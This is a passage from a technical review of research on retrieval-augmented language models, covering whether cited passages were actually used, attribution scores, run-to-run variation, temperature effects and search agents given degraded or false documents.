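| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (10.4–16.9) | 50 of 56 | 93% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% (12.6–19.4) | 66 of 70 | 98% | 0.9% |

Within the Qwen family, the share of claims that come from memory mostly rises with model size, though the 3B and 7B models are level. Llama 3.1 8B's share is almost twice that of the similarly sized Qwen model, so the model family also matters. The largest of these models has about 15 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the rise continues in today's much larger models.

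The four larger models cited passages for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as for claims from the context, so a citation doesn't show that the model used the passage. When asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages, although the edited text gave the year as 1952. In ordinary use the passages would also give 1977, and a reader who checked the citation would find nothing wrong.

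The instructions also affected the rate. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages, from one to ten, made no clear difference.

### What a repeated date shows

Abbas and colleagues repeated the test with smaller and larger changes to the dates. The table gives the share of claims they classed as coming from memory.

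| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Near (2 to 5 years) | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| Default (18 to 40 years) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| Far (120 to 200 years) | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Moving the date further can't change where the original answer came from, so most of the rise must come from models that read the edited passage and rejected an implausible value. Abbas and colleagues accept this and describe the measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. They regard the near setting as the closest to a test of where the answer came from.

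Even the near setting can misclassify claims in both directions. A model may take 1977 from the original passage but answer from memory when the edited passage gives 1974. The test would then attribute the original answer to memory, although it came from the text. Conversely, the test would attribute an answer to the passage if the model produced it from memory and adopted the passage's value only when the two disagreed. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but it adopted the false value for 191 of them. This shows that the model usually follows the passage when it conflicts with memory, but not which source it used when there was no conflict.

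Answers in which the model objects to the passage are also hard to attribute to either the passage or memory. In one, Qwen2.5-14B repeated an edited date of 2029 for the last season of *Jersey Shore*, then noted that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as coming from the context because they give the edited value. If they left these 140 answers out, the model's rate of claims from memory would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%. The number of objections rose from 43 with near dates to 193 with far ones. None of the near dates was impossible, so the model needed some knowledge of the facts to object to them.

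Three people who did not know the automatic labels judged 120 of this model's answers. When they reached a majority verdict, it matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the program had attributed the answer to the context and the judges had attributed it to memory. Most of these answers followed the passage while objecting to it.

### The original value in the title

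An earlier version of the experiment gave much higher rates because the program edited the body of each passage but not its title. A passage could be titled "2016 Summer Olympics" while its text gave the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" might have taken it from the title, but the program counted the answer as memory.

The researchers found the error by having people check the labels. These people disagreed with the program on 18 of 97 answers, and the error caused 15 of the disagreements. Depending on the test, the original value was still visible in a title or in the question for 31% to 95% of the claims first classed as coming from memory.

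| Model | Dataset | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |

ELI5's questions call for long explanations, and QAMPARI's have lists of answers. The corrected figures rest on only four claims from memory for ELI5 and three for QAMPARI. The uncorrected rates had all fallen between 12% and 22%, and Abbas and colleagues at first took this for a stable finding across datasets. But the same editing program prepared all the datasets, so their agreement is weak evidence for that finding.

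### Citations chosen after the answer

Wallat and colleagues reported a much higher figure, with up to 57% of citations post-rationalised. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, on questions from Natural Questions. After the model answered, they took a short phrase for which it had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document for the phrase. The added phrase alone is not evidence for any claim, so a citation to it suggests that the model was matching words.

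The results depended heavily on which document received the phrase. The model cited that document 12% of the time when it was chosen at random, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it. These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the new answer repeated the phrase.

The experiment is good evidence that the model often chose citations by superficial matching, but weaker evidence that the answers came from memory. The model could have taken the answer from a genuine passage and then added a citation to the altered one. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an article on penguins might also look like real but clumsy support. Wallat and colleagues point out that the test depends on the inserted text not changing how the model produces its answer.

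The gap between Wallat and colleagues' 57% and Abbas and colleagues' 1.2% to 15.7% is largely because the two studies measured different things. Wallat and colleagues measured how often a model cites a document they had altered to attract a citation, so 57% is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Abbas and colleagues measured how often an answer stayed the same when the evidence was changed. A model could do badly on either test and well on the other. The studies also used different models, and Command R+ is about seven times the size of the largest model Abbas and colleagues tested.

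Abbas and colleagues consider the title error the most important part of the explanation. The error shows how easily a substitution test can overestimate reliance on memory, but it can't account for Wallat and colleagues' 57%, because they didn't replace any values. It explains only why the uncorrected rates looked closer to that figure.

### Detecting answers from memory

Editing the passages and asking again means generating a new answer for each claim, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether scores that need less computation could identify the claims they had classed as coming from memory. As before, an AUROC of 0.5 means a score does no better than chance.

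| Method | What it compares | Range over six models | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The claim and the passages | 0.452–0.553 | 0.514 |
| Leave-one-out | The claim's probability with and without a passage | 0.541–0.667 | 0.613 |
| Whole context removed | The claim's probability with and without any passages | 0.619–0.751 | 0.699 |
| Token-level contrast | The model's uncertainty at the disputed value, with and without passages | 0.697–0.877 | 0.788 |

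The entailment check uses a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues argue that the structure of the problem makes this check fail, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument is sound for ordinary passages, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it, because the checker was given edited passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 passages cited for claims from memory contained the value in the claim, compared with 96.5% of those cited for claims from the context. Searching each passage for that value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checker failed because it didn't detect wrong dates, and three other entailment models did little better.

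Leave-one-out does only slightly better than chance. ContextCite, which Abbas and colleagues ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.507. Their explanation is that removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer, whereas changing a value forces the model to choose between two values.

The token-level contrast measures entropy only where the disputed date appears, with and without the passages. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when one token dominates. Adding the passages changes entropy little if the model has memorized the date, because entropy is already low, but reduces it sharply if the model hasn't. Averaging over the whole sentence hides this difference because most of the words have nothing to do with the date.

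This contrast measures what the model knows rather than what it used to answer. Among the 220 values that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without passages, it repeated the original value in 13.2% of cases after the edit, compared with 2.9% for the values it couldn't produce. Knowing a value is therefore a useful clue that the model answered from memory. But among the claims that the model already knew, where a detector is most needed, AUROC fell to 0.651. AUROC also fell, from 0.760 to 0.668, when the method had to search all the numbers in an answer instead of being given the disputed value.

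A detector this weak isn't much use for warning readers. Let c be the cost of missing a claim from memory divided by the cost of a false warning. Warnings are worthwhile only if

share of warnings that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

If missing a claim from memory is as bad as prompting an unnecessary check, more than half of the warnings would have to be right for them to be worthwhile. The highest share for any of the six models was 45%, partly because claims from memory are rare. Warnings could be worthwhile if a missed claim is much worse than an unnecessary check. If it is five times as bad, they would reduce the total harm from both errors by 46% for Qwen2.5-14B, but only if the system flagged 35% of its claims.

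### When the model has learned the passage

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (July 2026), Trinh, Zhu and Szyller controlled the model's knowledge directly by training it on some of the documents. Their benchmark has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with three passages from documents used in the training and three from documents the model had never seen. They applied ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods to Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B before and after this training.

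The passage rankings changed a great deal. Agreement between the rankings before and after was 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top places count most. Two random orderings of six passages would have an agreement of a little over 0.3, so the lowest figures are close to chance. The scores themselves also fell for the three methods that use the probability of the response, but changed only slightly for TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations.

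Trinh and colleagues treat these changes as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its contents. But a leave-one-out score should fall in this case, because removing the passage matters less when the model can answer without it. The low score does not show that the passage is irrelevant, and a system that discarded low-scoring passages could throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

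They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training documents, reasoning that a relevant passage with a low score must duplicate something the model knows. All four methods did about as well as guessing, with the best at 52% correct. This test is rather harsh, because the labels describe where each passage came from and not whether the model used it. A passage from the training documents may not help with the question, and the model may not have learned it. The result does show that a low score alone isn't enough to tell whether a model knows what a passage contains.

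### Training a model to report its sources

A model could also be trained to tell the user what influenced its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) first tests whether models already do this accurately. The test gives a model a question and a piece of information that points to a particular answer, then samples four answers without that information. The information counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once without it. It counts as non-influential if the model didn't give that answer with it, or gave it at least three times without it. The test excludes cases with exactly two matches.

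The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on influential and non-influential cases, so a model that always gives the same report scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 when the information was a suggestion from the user. Nine of them acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that made no difference.

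The training method, CREDIT, takes a model's own responses and rewrites only the last line, which states what the answer relied on. The new line names the information if the test found it influential and otherwise reads "none". The researchers trained four open models on these responses, with information from user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86. It was only 0.50 when the researchers trained the model with labels shuffled between examples, so the gain came from more than learning the format.

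A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models seldom arrive at a wrong suggestion on their own, so the figure of 0.86 is less impressive than it looks. The more informative cases are those where the answer agrees with the suggestion and the user can't tell whether the suggestion affected it. On these, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77. Balanced accuracy also rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on FaithEval's passages, which are written to support false answers to science questions and resemble retrieved text more closely than the suggestions do.

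Training on user suggestions alone made the model's reports about other sources worse. Qwen3-8B's score on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53 because it had learned to credit either the user or no source. In another experiment, the researchers trained the same model to acknowledge a suggestion in its reasoning. Balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answers, so the improvement would not have informed the user.

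Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models can observe their own workings. The labels show whether removing a piece of information would change the answer, not where the answer came from. If a model already knows a fact that it reads in a passage, it should report "none", even if it copied the fact from the passage. The same rule gives a misleading label when two passages contain the same answer. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the correct report for each is "none", although the model may have needed one of them. The tests with several pieces of information used pieces that disagreed, so they don't cover this case, which is probably common in retrieval. For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend also running the model again without each piece of information. That check would also miss redundant passages unless it removed them together.

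## Consistency across runs, temperatures and harmless edits

Running a model again without a passage shows the passage's effect only if the model would otherwise have repeated its answer. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answer might have changed even with the passage left in.

### Why one run of each is not enough

Suppose that with clean context a model answers "Malfunkshun" in 70% of runs and "Pearl Jam" in the other 30%. Two clean runs then disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, so comparing one clean run with one edited run will show a changed answer just as often even if the edit has no effect. The comparison can also miss a real effect, because if the edit swapped the two percentages, the clean and edited runs would still agree 42% of the time.

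Over hundreds of questions, a second clean run gives the rate of chance changes, as in Fasolino's study. For a single question, a researcher has to sample several answers under each condition. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn this into a test:

1. Sample k answers to the clean prompt and k to the edited one.
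2. Score the similarity in meaning of every pair of clean answers, then of every pair with one clean and one edited answer.
3. Compute T, the difference between these two sets of scores.
4. Shuffle all 2k answers into two random groups, recompute T and repeat this B times.

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as large as the original) / (1 + B)

A small p means that random grouping rarely produces a difference this large. With k = 1 there are no pairs of clean answers, so the test can't be run. Three runs aren't enough either. If all three clean answers are "Malfunkshun" and all three edited ones are "Soundgarden", 2 of the 20 ways to divide the six answers give the same T, so p is about 0.10. Four runs of each lower p to about 0.03. The test detects only differences that the similarity score registers, and such scores can miss a changed date or figure.

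### Temperature

Much of the randomness comes from a setting called temperature. At each step a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

p(vₖ) = exp(lₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T)

Here lₖ is the logit of token vₖ and T is now the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it out. Take three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0:

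| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 23.5% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 48.9% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 61.4% |

A language model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, nearly all of them nonsense at any given point in a text. If one sensible token has a logit of 15 and 100,000 others have a logit of 0, the sensible one has a probability of 97% at a temperature of 1, 31% at 1.4 and under 2% at 2. A model's output can therefore go from fluent to garbled over a narrow range of temperatures.

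At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the most likely token, but its answers can still differ between runs. *M-GATE* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can reverse their order and change the rest of the answer. Such differences can come from the hardware or the batching of requests, which researchers who use a hosted model don't control. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites an earlier test of five models at supposedly deterministic settings, in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

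*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these variations in token probabilities. They were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This is a problem for tests with edited context, because the probability of a name may well fall in that middle range when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. Retrieval can also vary between runs, although *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) found that the main approximate search algorithms can return identical results every time.

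### Temperature and edits together

TempPerturb-Eval (Zhou et al., December 2025) varied the temperature and the context in the same experiment. It used 600 questions from HotpotQA. Half were bridge questions, which require the model to identify an intermediate entity, and half were comparisons between two entities. Each type had 100 questions with two supporting sentences, 100 with three and 100 with four. The five models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and deepseek-reasoner.

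The models received only the supporting sentences, either intact or with the later ones removed, replaced or masked by blanking out the names. Each edit affected one sentence when there were two or three, and two when there were four. With eleven temperatures up to 2.0 and three runs per condition, the design requires 396,000 answers.

The researchers had GPT-4o turn HotpotQA's short reference answers into full sentences, then calculated each response's BERTScore against the corresponding sentence. Below a temperature of 1.4, the GPT models scored 0.95 to 0.97, the Llama models 0.92 to 0.93 and deepseek-reasoner 0.90. The GPT models' scores fell sharply from 1.4 upwards. The Llama models' scores began to decline at 0.6, but more gradually, and deepseek-reasoner's hardly changed. At 2.0, deepseek-reasoner scored highest, followed by the Llama models and then the GPT models.

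The edits hurt performance more at high temperatures. At a temperature of 2.0, GPT-4o's performance dropped little when names were masked and much more when sentences were missing or replaced. The decline with temperature was nearly the same for bridge and comparison questions.

To measure how much repeated answers varied, Zhou and colleagues used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation s of the scores divided by their mean x̄:

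CV = s / x̄

Scores of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97 have a standard deviation of 0.02 and a CV of 2.1%. For most models, temperature affected the CV more than the type of edit did. Llama 3.1 8B was a partial exception, because its variation on bridge questions depended on both.

The researchers also read the GPT-4o and deepseek-reasoner responses that worsened most after an edit. At temperature 0.6, removing or replacing sentences often led to a refusal. Asked whether Indiana University or Ohio State has the country's third-largest campus, GPT-4o replied that the document didn't contain the information. Other responses were fluent but wrong. At temperature 2.0, many were garbled, mixing code fragments, random tokens and several languages. These are the extreme cases, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

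### How much the thresholds show

The sharp decline of the GPT models is convincing, since garbled text is bad by any measure. The smaller differences are harder to trust because BERTScore measures similarity to a reference sentence. Suppose a response matches a 12-token reference perfectly except for one wrong name, whose vector has a similarity of 0.85 to the right one. The response scores 0.99, higher than any model's average. A refusal scores much lower, even though refusing may be the right response when the evidence has been removed. deepseek-reasoner sometimes answered with a single word, such as "Brewery", which lowers its similarity to a full sentence whether or not the word is correct.

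Another problem with the CV is that it depends on where the scale starts, and Zhou and colleagues appear to have used BERTScores without the rescaling that spreads them out. If unrelated sentences score 0.85 on average, rescaling turns three answers' scores of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97 into 0.53, 0.67 and 0.80, which raises their CV from 2.1% to 20%.

The finding that temperature matters more than the type of edit also depends on the range tested. If the experiment had stopped at a temperature of 1.0, the GPT models would have shown little effect from it. Few developers would choose 2.0 for answering questions from documents.

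Masking also tests something different from substitution. A masked sentence contains no false name to adopt, so the model can only remember, infer, guess or decline. GPT-4o's small loss under masking therefore doesn't show how it would respond to a wrong name. The experiment also had no retriever, so it can't show how retrieval errors and temperature combine. Zhou and colleagues leave that question to later work.

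Deepseek-reasoner probably appeared stable across temperatures because the temperature setting had no effect. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its API accepts the setting for this model without an error but ignores it. If the researchers used that API, as the model's name suggests, their eleven temperatures were eleven repetitions of one condition, and they have no evidence for their advice to choose deepseek-reasoner for stable results across temperatures. They also report that the model's sensitivity to edits emerged from a temperature of 0.2, which must have been chance if the setting did nothing.

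Temperature sweeps like this one are impossible on many newer models. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* page, its V4 models also ignore the temperature setting without returning an error. Anthropic's *migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 reject any non-default temperature with an error, so researchers at least know that the setting didn't work. On OpenAI's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature only with reasoning turned off. Researchers can still run these models repeatedly at their default settings.

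### Ten runs of a working system

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, tested a system that answers questions about software products. They asked it 739 questions ten times each, with the same model, documents and settings. The model determines what to search for and how often, so the retrieved text can differ between runs.

The system retrieved the page known to contain the answer in 61.5% of all runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of the questions and in all ten runs for 50.9%. For the 18.5% of questions where it found the page in only some runs, it succeeded about 57% of the time.

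A language model then compared the answers to each question in pairs. Of the 33,255 pairs, 8,092 (24%) were not equivalent. A researcher who compared one clean run of this system with one edited run would therefore find a changed answer for about a quarter of the questions even if the edit had no effect. Most of the differences began before the final answer, often because the model ran a different number of searches at the start. But in 185 pairs, the answers directly contradicted each other even though the retrieval steps were the same.

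The mean BERTScore between answers was 0.90, but the mean BLEU score, which measures shared wording, was 0.49. Gupta and colleagues conclude that repeated answers usually agree in meaning but differ in wording. The pairwise judgements are better evidence for this than the mean BERTScore, which can be 0.90 even when a quarter of the pairs disagree. However, no human checked the judge model.

### Changes of style and format

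Edits that leave the evidence intact should not change the answer's meaning. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested many such edits in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*. They took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each, and changed the passages' style, sentence order, format or metadata. A language model checked that the old and new versions implied each other.

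The researchers separately checked for paraphrases that had changed the form of a name, and dropped those passages. If a paraphrase turns "President Roosevelt" into "Roosevelt", a model may copy the new form correctly and still fail a text match against the old one.

For each passage, the researchers recorded whether the answer went from right to wrong, from wrong to right or neither. Average accuracy hides such changes when they cancel out. These are the results for Mistral 7B on questions that it could answer unaided, with passages that contained the answer:

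| Edit | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler wording | 7.3% | 7.7% | 73.0% | 73.4% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 5.9% | 6.5% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| Sentences in reverse order | 5.4% | 5.2% | 69.9% | 69.7% |
| Markdown format | 4.0% | 3.5% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| HTML format | 9.3% | 3.7% | 70.8% | 65.2% |
| Date from before the model's training cut-off | 2.6% | 2.5% | 65.0% | 64.9% |

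Simpler wording changed the outcome in 15% of cases but barely moved the average, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Random variation could also produce this balance, but it should affect every test about equally, and adding a date (last row) changed only 5.1% of outcomes. Random variation therefore probably explains no more than about a third of the 15%. HTML was clearly harmful, with more than twice as many losses as gains.

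Mistral's outcomes were only slightly more stable when it already knew the answer. When the passages used simpler wording, the outcome stayed the same for 85.0% of them if Mistral could answer unaided and 83.0% if it couldn't.

The researchers then built a harder set from cases in which both Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B had changed their outcome. GPT-4o's outcome stayed the same in 89% of these cases when the metadata attributed the passage to Twitter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was stable under 84.5% of the style changes, compared with 96.5% for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from.

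Training on pairs of original and edited passages raised Llama's stability under style changes from 10.0% to 96.5% on the hard set. The starting figure is low by design because the cases were chosen partly for Llama's failures on them. On another set, with different questions and passages from Bing, the same training raised stability only from 87.5% to 88.5%. A method that trained the model to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones reached 94.5%.

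### Metamorphic tests of a changing collection

Kim and colleagues ran their metamorphic tests on four sets of questions about financial documents and one, RepLiQA, about invented people and places. They kept a question only if GPT-5-mini answered it wrongly without documents and correctly with them in all ten trials. They sampled 300 questions from each set and ran each question under 19 edits, for 28,500 edited runs in total.

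A violation is a pair of answers that breaks the expected relation, such as a changed answer after a harmless edit. The average violation rates ranged from 4.9% to 10.2%, depending on the dataset and on whether the edit came before or after retrieval. These are the rates for edits made after retrieval on two of the datasets:

| Edit | RepLiQA | ConvFinQA |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in 1% of characters | 9.7% | 4.3% |
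| Off-topic sentence added | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| Garbled sentence added | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| Filler on the right topic added | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| Code or similar fragments inserted | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| Passage split in two | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| Contradicting passage added | 18.0% | 23.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the system tolerates small spelling and format errors well. It may be even more tolerant than that. Six different edits produced the same violation rate on ConvFinQA and nearly the same rate on RepLiQA, which suggests a common cause that has little to do with the edits. The model's answers to some questions may be unstable. Ten correct clean trials don't rule this out, because a model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will get all ten right about a third of the time. Rerunning the clean prompts would show how many of these violations the edits caused.

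Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure every source of randomness, but they repeated the judge model's verdict five times for each of 100 RepLiQA cases, and the verdicts were unanimous in 94. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs by hand, and each agreed with the judge on 93% to 95%.

The failure rate for contradictions is high partly because of how the test defines a pass. The original statement is still in the prompt, but the model passes only if it adopts the new claim, acknowledges the conflict or abstains. In one case, the model answered that a yoga studio had launched virtual reality meditation classes, and it kept that answer after the researchers added a contrary claim. This counted as a failure, although the original statement still supported the answer.

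Changing how documents are split into chunks had clearer effects. Splitting chunks before indexing led to violations in 14.7% of cases on one financial dataset, compared with 2.0% when the researchers split the text after retrieval. The retriever returned only one chunk, so moving a boundary could remove the evidence from the prompt. When asked about an obstacle in a runner's marathon training, the system first answered that she had sprained her ankle. After the boundaries moved, it answered that she had to balance training with a full-time job.

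Scored against the answer key, the metamorphic test detected faults with an F1 of 0.927 on RepLiQA and 1.000 on the financial sets. The best of four standard metrics that score one answer at a time reached 0.570. Kim and colleagues point out that the perfect scores follow from the design. Every clean answer was correct and the financial answers are single numbers, so an answer that stays the same after a harmless edit is always correct.

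### When a small change is not harmless

Character errors are harmful when they destroy evidence. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) tested systems that read scanned documents with optical character recognition. On one type of document, answers were only 53.0% accurate when recognition accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 100% when the systems had perfect transcripts. The errors evidently fell on text that the questions needed. Typing errors in the question can also do harm, and Perçin and colleagues found that the effect of these errors on the final answer mostly followed their effect on the retriever.

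Rewording a question can also have a large effect. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), GPT-4o mini's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 37.0% to 23.8% when people reworded the questions without changing their meaning. The model in the tested systems decides whether to retrieve anything. On SQuAD, that decision flipped often at every temperature from 0 to 1.

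The order of the passages shouldn't matter either. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models five passages, including one with the answer, and found that the models' answers varied substantially with the order. This happened even when the passage with the answer always came first, so its position can't be the only cause. A test that replaces a passage should therefore put the new one in the same place.

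### Consistently wrong

These measures of stability don't require the answer to be right. In the tests by Yang, Wu and colleagues, Mistral was most stable when it didn't know the answer and the passage didn't contain it. The outcome stayed the same in about 99% of these cases because the model was wrong both times. Three identical wrong answers have a coefficient of variation of zero. The system that Gupta and colleagues tested failed to retrieve the listed page in all ten runs for 30.6% of the questions, though another page may sometimes have contained the answer.

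Two systems with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. Suppose one answers the same 80% of questions correctly on every run and repeats the same wrong answers to the rest. The other has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on every run. Taking the most common of five answers raises the second system's accuracy to at least 94%, but leaves the first at 80%. Repeated runs of the first system would only make its errors look more reliable, because the wrong answers would agree.

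*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) points out that a question that calls for a long answer may have several valid ones, so a system can vary its response and be right each time. The paper recommends measuring the consistency of the retriever, the generator and the whole system separately. For instance, if the retriever returns the same irrelevant passages every time, the generator may consistently repeat an error that better passages would have corrected.

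## Edited evidence in agents that search repeatedly

A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, chooses which results to read and decides when to answer, so it can respond to poor passages by searching again. Editing one document can therefore change every later step. If the edited document names the wrong company, the agent's next query will probably be about that company. The agent may also look for a second source and drop the false claim. In both cases, the agent soon retrieves different documents than it would have without the edit, so its final answer reflects both the edit and every later search.

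A fixed set of edited passages is not enough to test an agent that searches repeatedly, because the agent may word a query so that the search misses the edited passage, or find an intact copy of the same fact elsewhere. Some researchers add altered documents to the whole collection and log which ones the agent opens. Others insert altered documents into whatever results a query returns, or generate a new document for every query.

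Tests that supply all the passages at once can also miss effects that appear when an agent has to choose which documents to open. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, wrote questions about fictional worlds, so no model could already know the answers. The first page of results had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. For nine of ten models, putting the wrong document above the right one clearly raised the rate of wrong answers, by 7.6 to 66.0 percentage points. The rise was 26.0 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The searching agents had only three tool calls and saw only a nine-word preview of each document until they opened it, so the two tasks also differ in difficulty.

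### A new document for every query

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, July 2026) replaces the search engine with a document generator. Each time the agent searches, Gemma 4 31B writes one document of about 100 words in response to the query. The program first decides at random, at rates the researcher sets, whether the document will look trustworthy, be relevant and be factually correct.

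One query was about Debussy's use of orchestral colour. The untrustworthy document was accurate but written as clickbait, and the generator gives such documents a web address from a list of misleading websites. The irrelevant document described a siege of Sparta in 272 BC. The false one described Debussy as a Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord.

Rousseau and colleagues lowered one rate at a time to 50% or 0% and kept the other two at 100%. With the clean setting, this gives seven conditions. In each condition, twelve systems answered 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about obscure facts that take many searches to find, for a total of 33,600 runs, each limited to 100 searches. Six of the systems were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and the other six used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

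This design gives every agent evidence of the same quality, however it words its queries. It is less realistic than a real search, which returns several documents at once that may disagree. The clean condition may also contain some factual errors. Three people checked a sample of 50 documents, and in 13 of their 69 judgements on supposedly factual documents, they said the document contained errors.

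### Credit for not answering

If every document is false, declining to answer is better than giving a wrong answer, but accuracy counts both as failures. Rousseau and colleagues therefore define a reliability-aware score:

ρ = T × R × F

score = 1 for a correct answer

score = 1 − ρ if the agent abstains or runs out of searches

score = 0 for a wrong answer or one in an unreadable format

T, R and F are the shares of the documents in the run that were trustworthy, relevant and factual. Suppose an agent searches four times and gets four trustworthy, relevant documents, one of which is false. Then ρ = 1 × 1 × 0.75, so abstaining scores 0.25. If all four were false, abstaining would score 1, the same as a correct answer.

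The agents' outcomes are a better guide than their scores. An agent that uses up 100 searches without answering gets the same credit as one that promptly says it doesn't know, and a correct answer from memory gets full credit even if every document was false. The published average scores for the GPT systems are also higher than their outcomes allow. For GPT-5-mini at low effort, the outcomes in the three fully degraded conditions give an average of 0.78, but the published figure is 0.90.

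### How the systems failed

This table gives percentages of 400 runs, with the two datasets combined.

| System | Documents | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Clean | 80.2 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| | Untrustworthy | 79.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Irrelevant | 14.5 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| | False | 10.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-mini (low) | Clean | 71.0 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
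| | Untrustworthy | 62.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| | Irrelevant | 31.2 | 24.8 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| | False | 29.0 | 26.0 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-mini (high) | Clean | 63.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 32.0 |
| | Untrustworthy | 33.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 62.7 |
| | Irrelevant | 24.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 70.0 |
| | False | 24.2 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 63.5 |

Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, was barely affected by how reputable its sources looked. This did no harm here, because the disreputable documents were true. GPT-5-mini was more cautious and did worse as a result. At high effort, its correct answers fell by almost half, mostly because it kept searching until it reached the limit. No condition combined a disreputable source with a false claim, where caution should help.

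Search-R1's wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2% when its searches returned irrelevant documents, while GPT-5-mini mostly abstained at low effort and ran out of searches at high effort. Better queries couldn't have helped, because in this condition the generator produces off-topic documents whatever the query. Search-R1 was trained with rewards for correct answers in the right format, which may be why it almost never declines to answer. Rousseau and colleagues attribute the open systems' brittleness to narrow rewards. However, those systems also differ from the GPT models in size and prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training.

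Recognising bad evidence did not reliably prevent wrong answers. SpiqaDR, a 3-billion-parameter agent, flagged irrelevant documents in nearly 80% of the sampled reasoning steps on BrowseComp-Plus and nearly 100% on HotpotQA, but still gave a wrong answer in 52.2% of runs.

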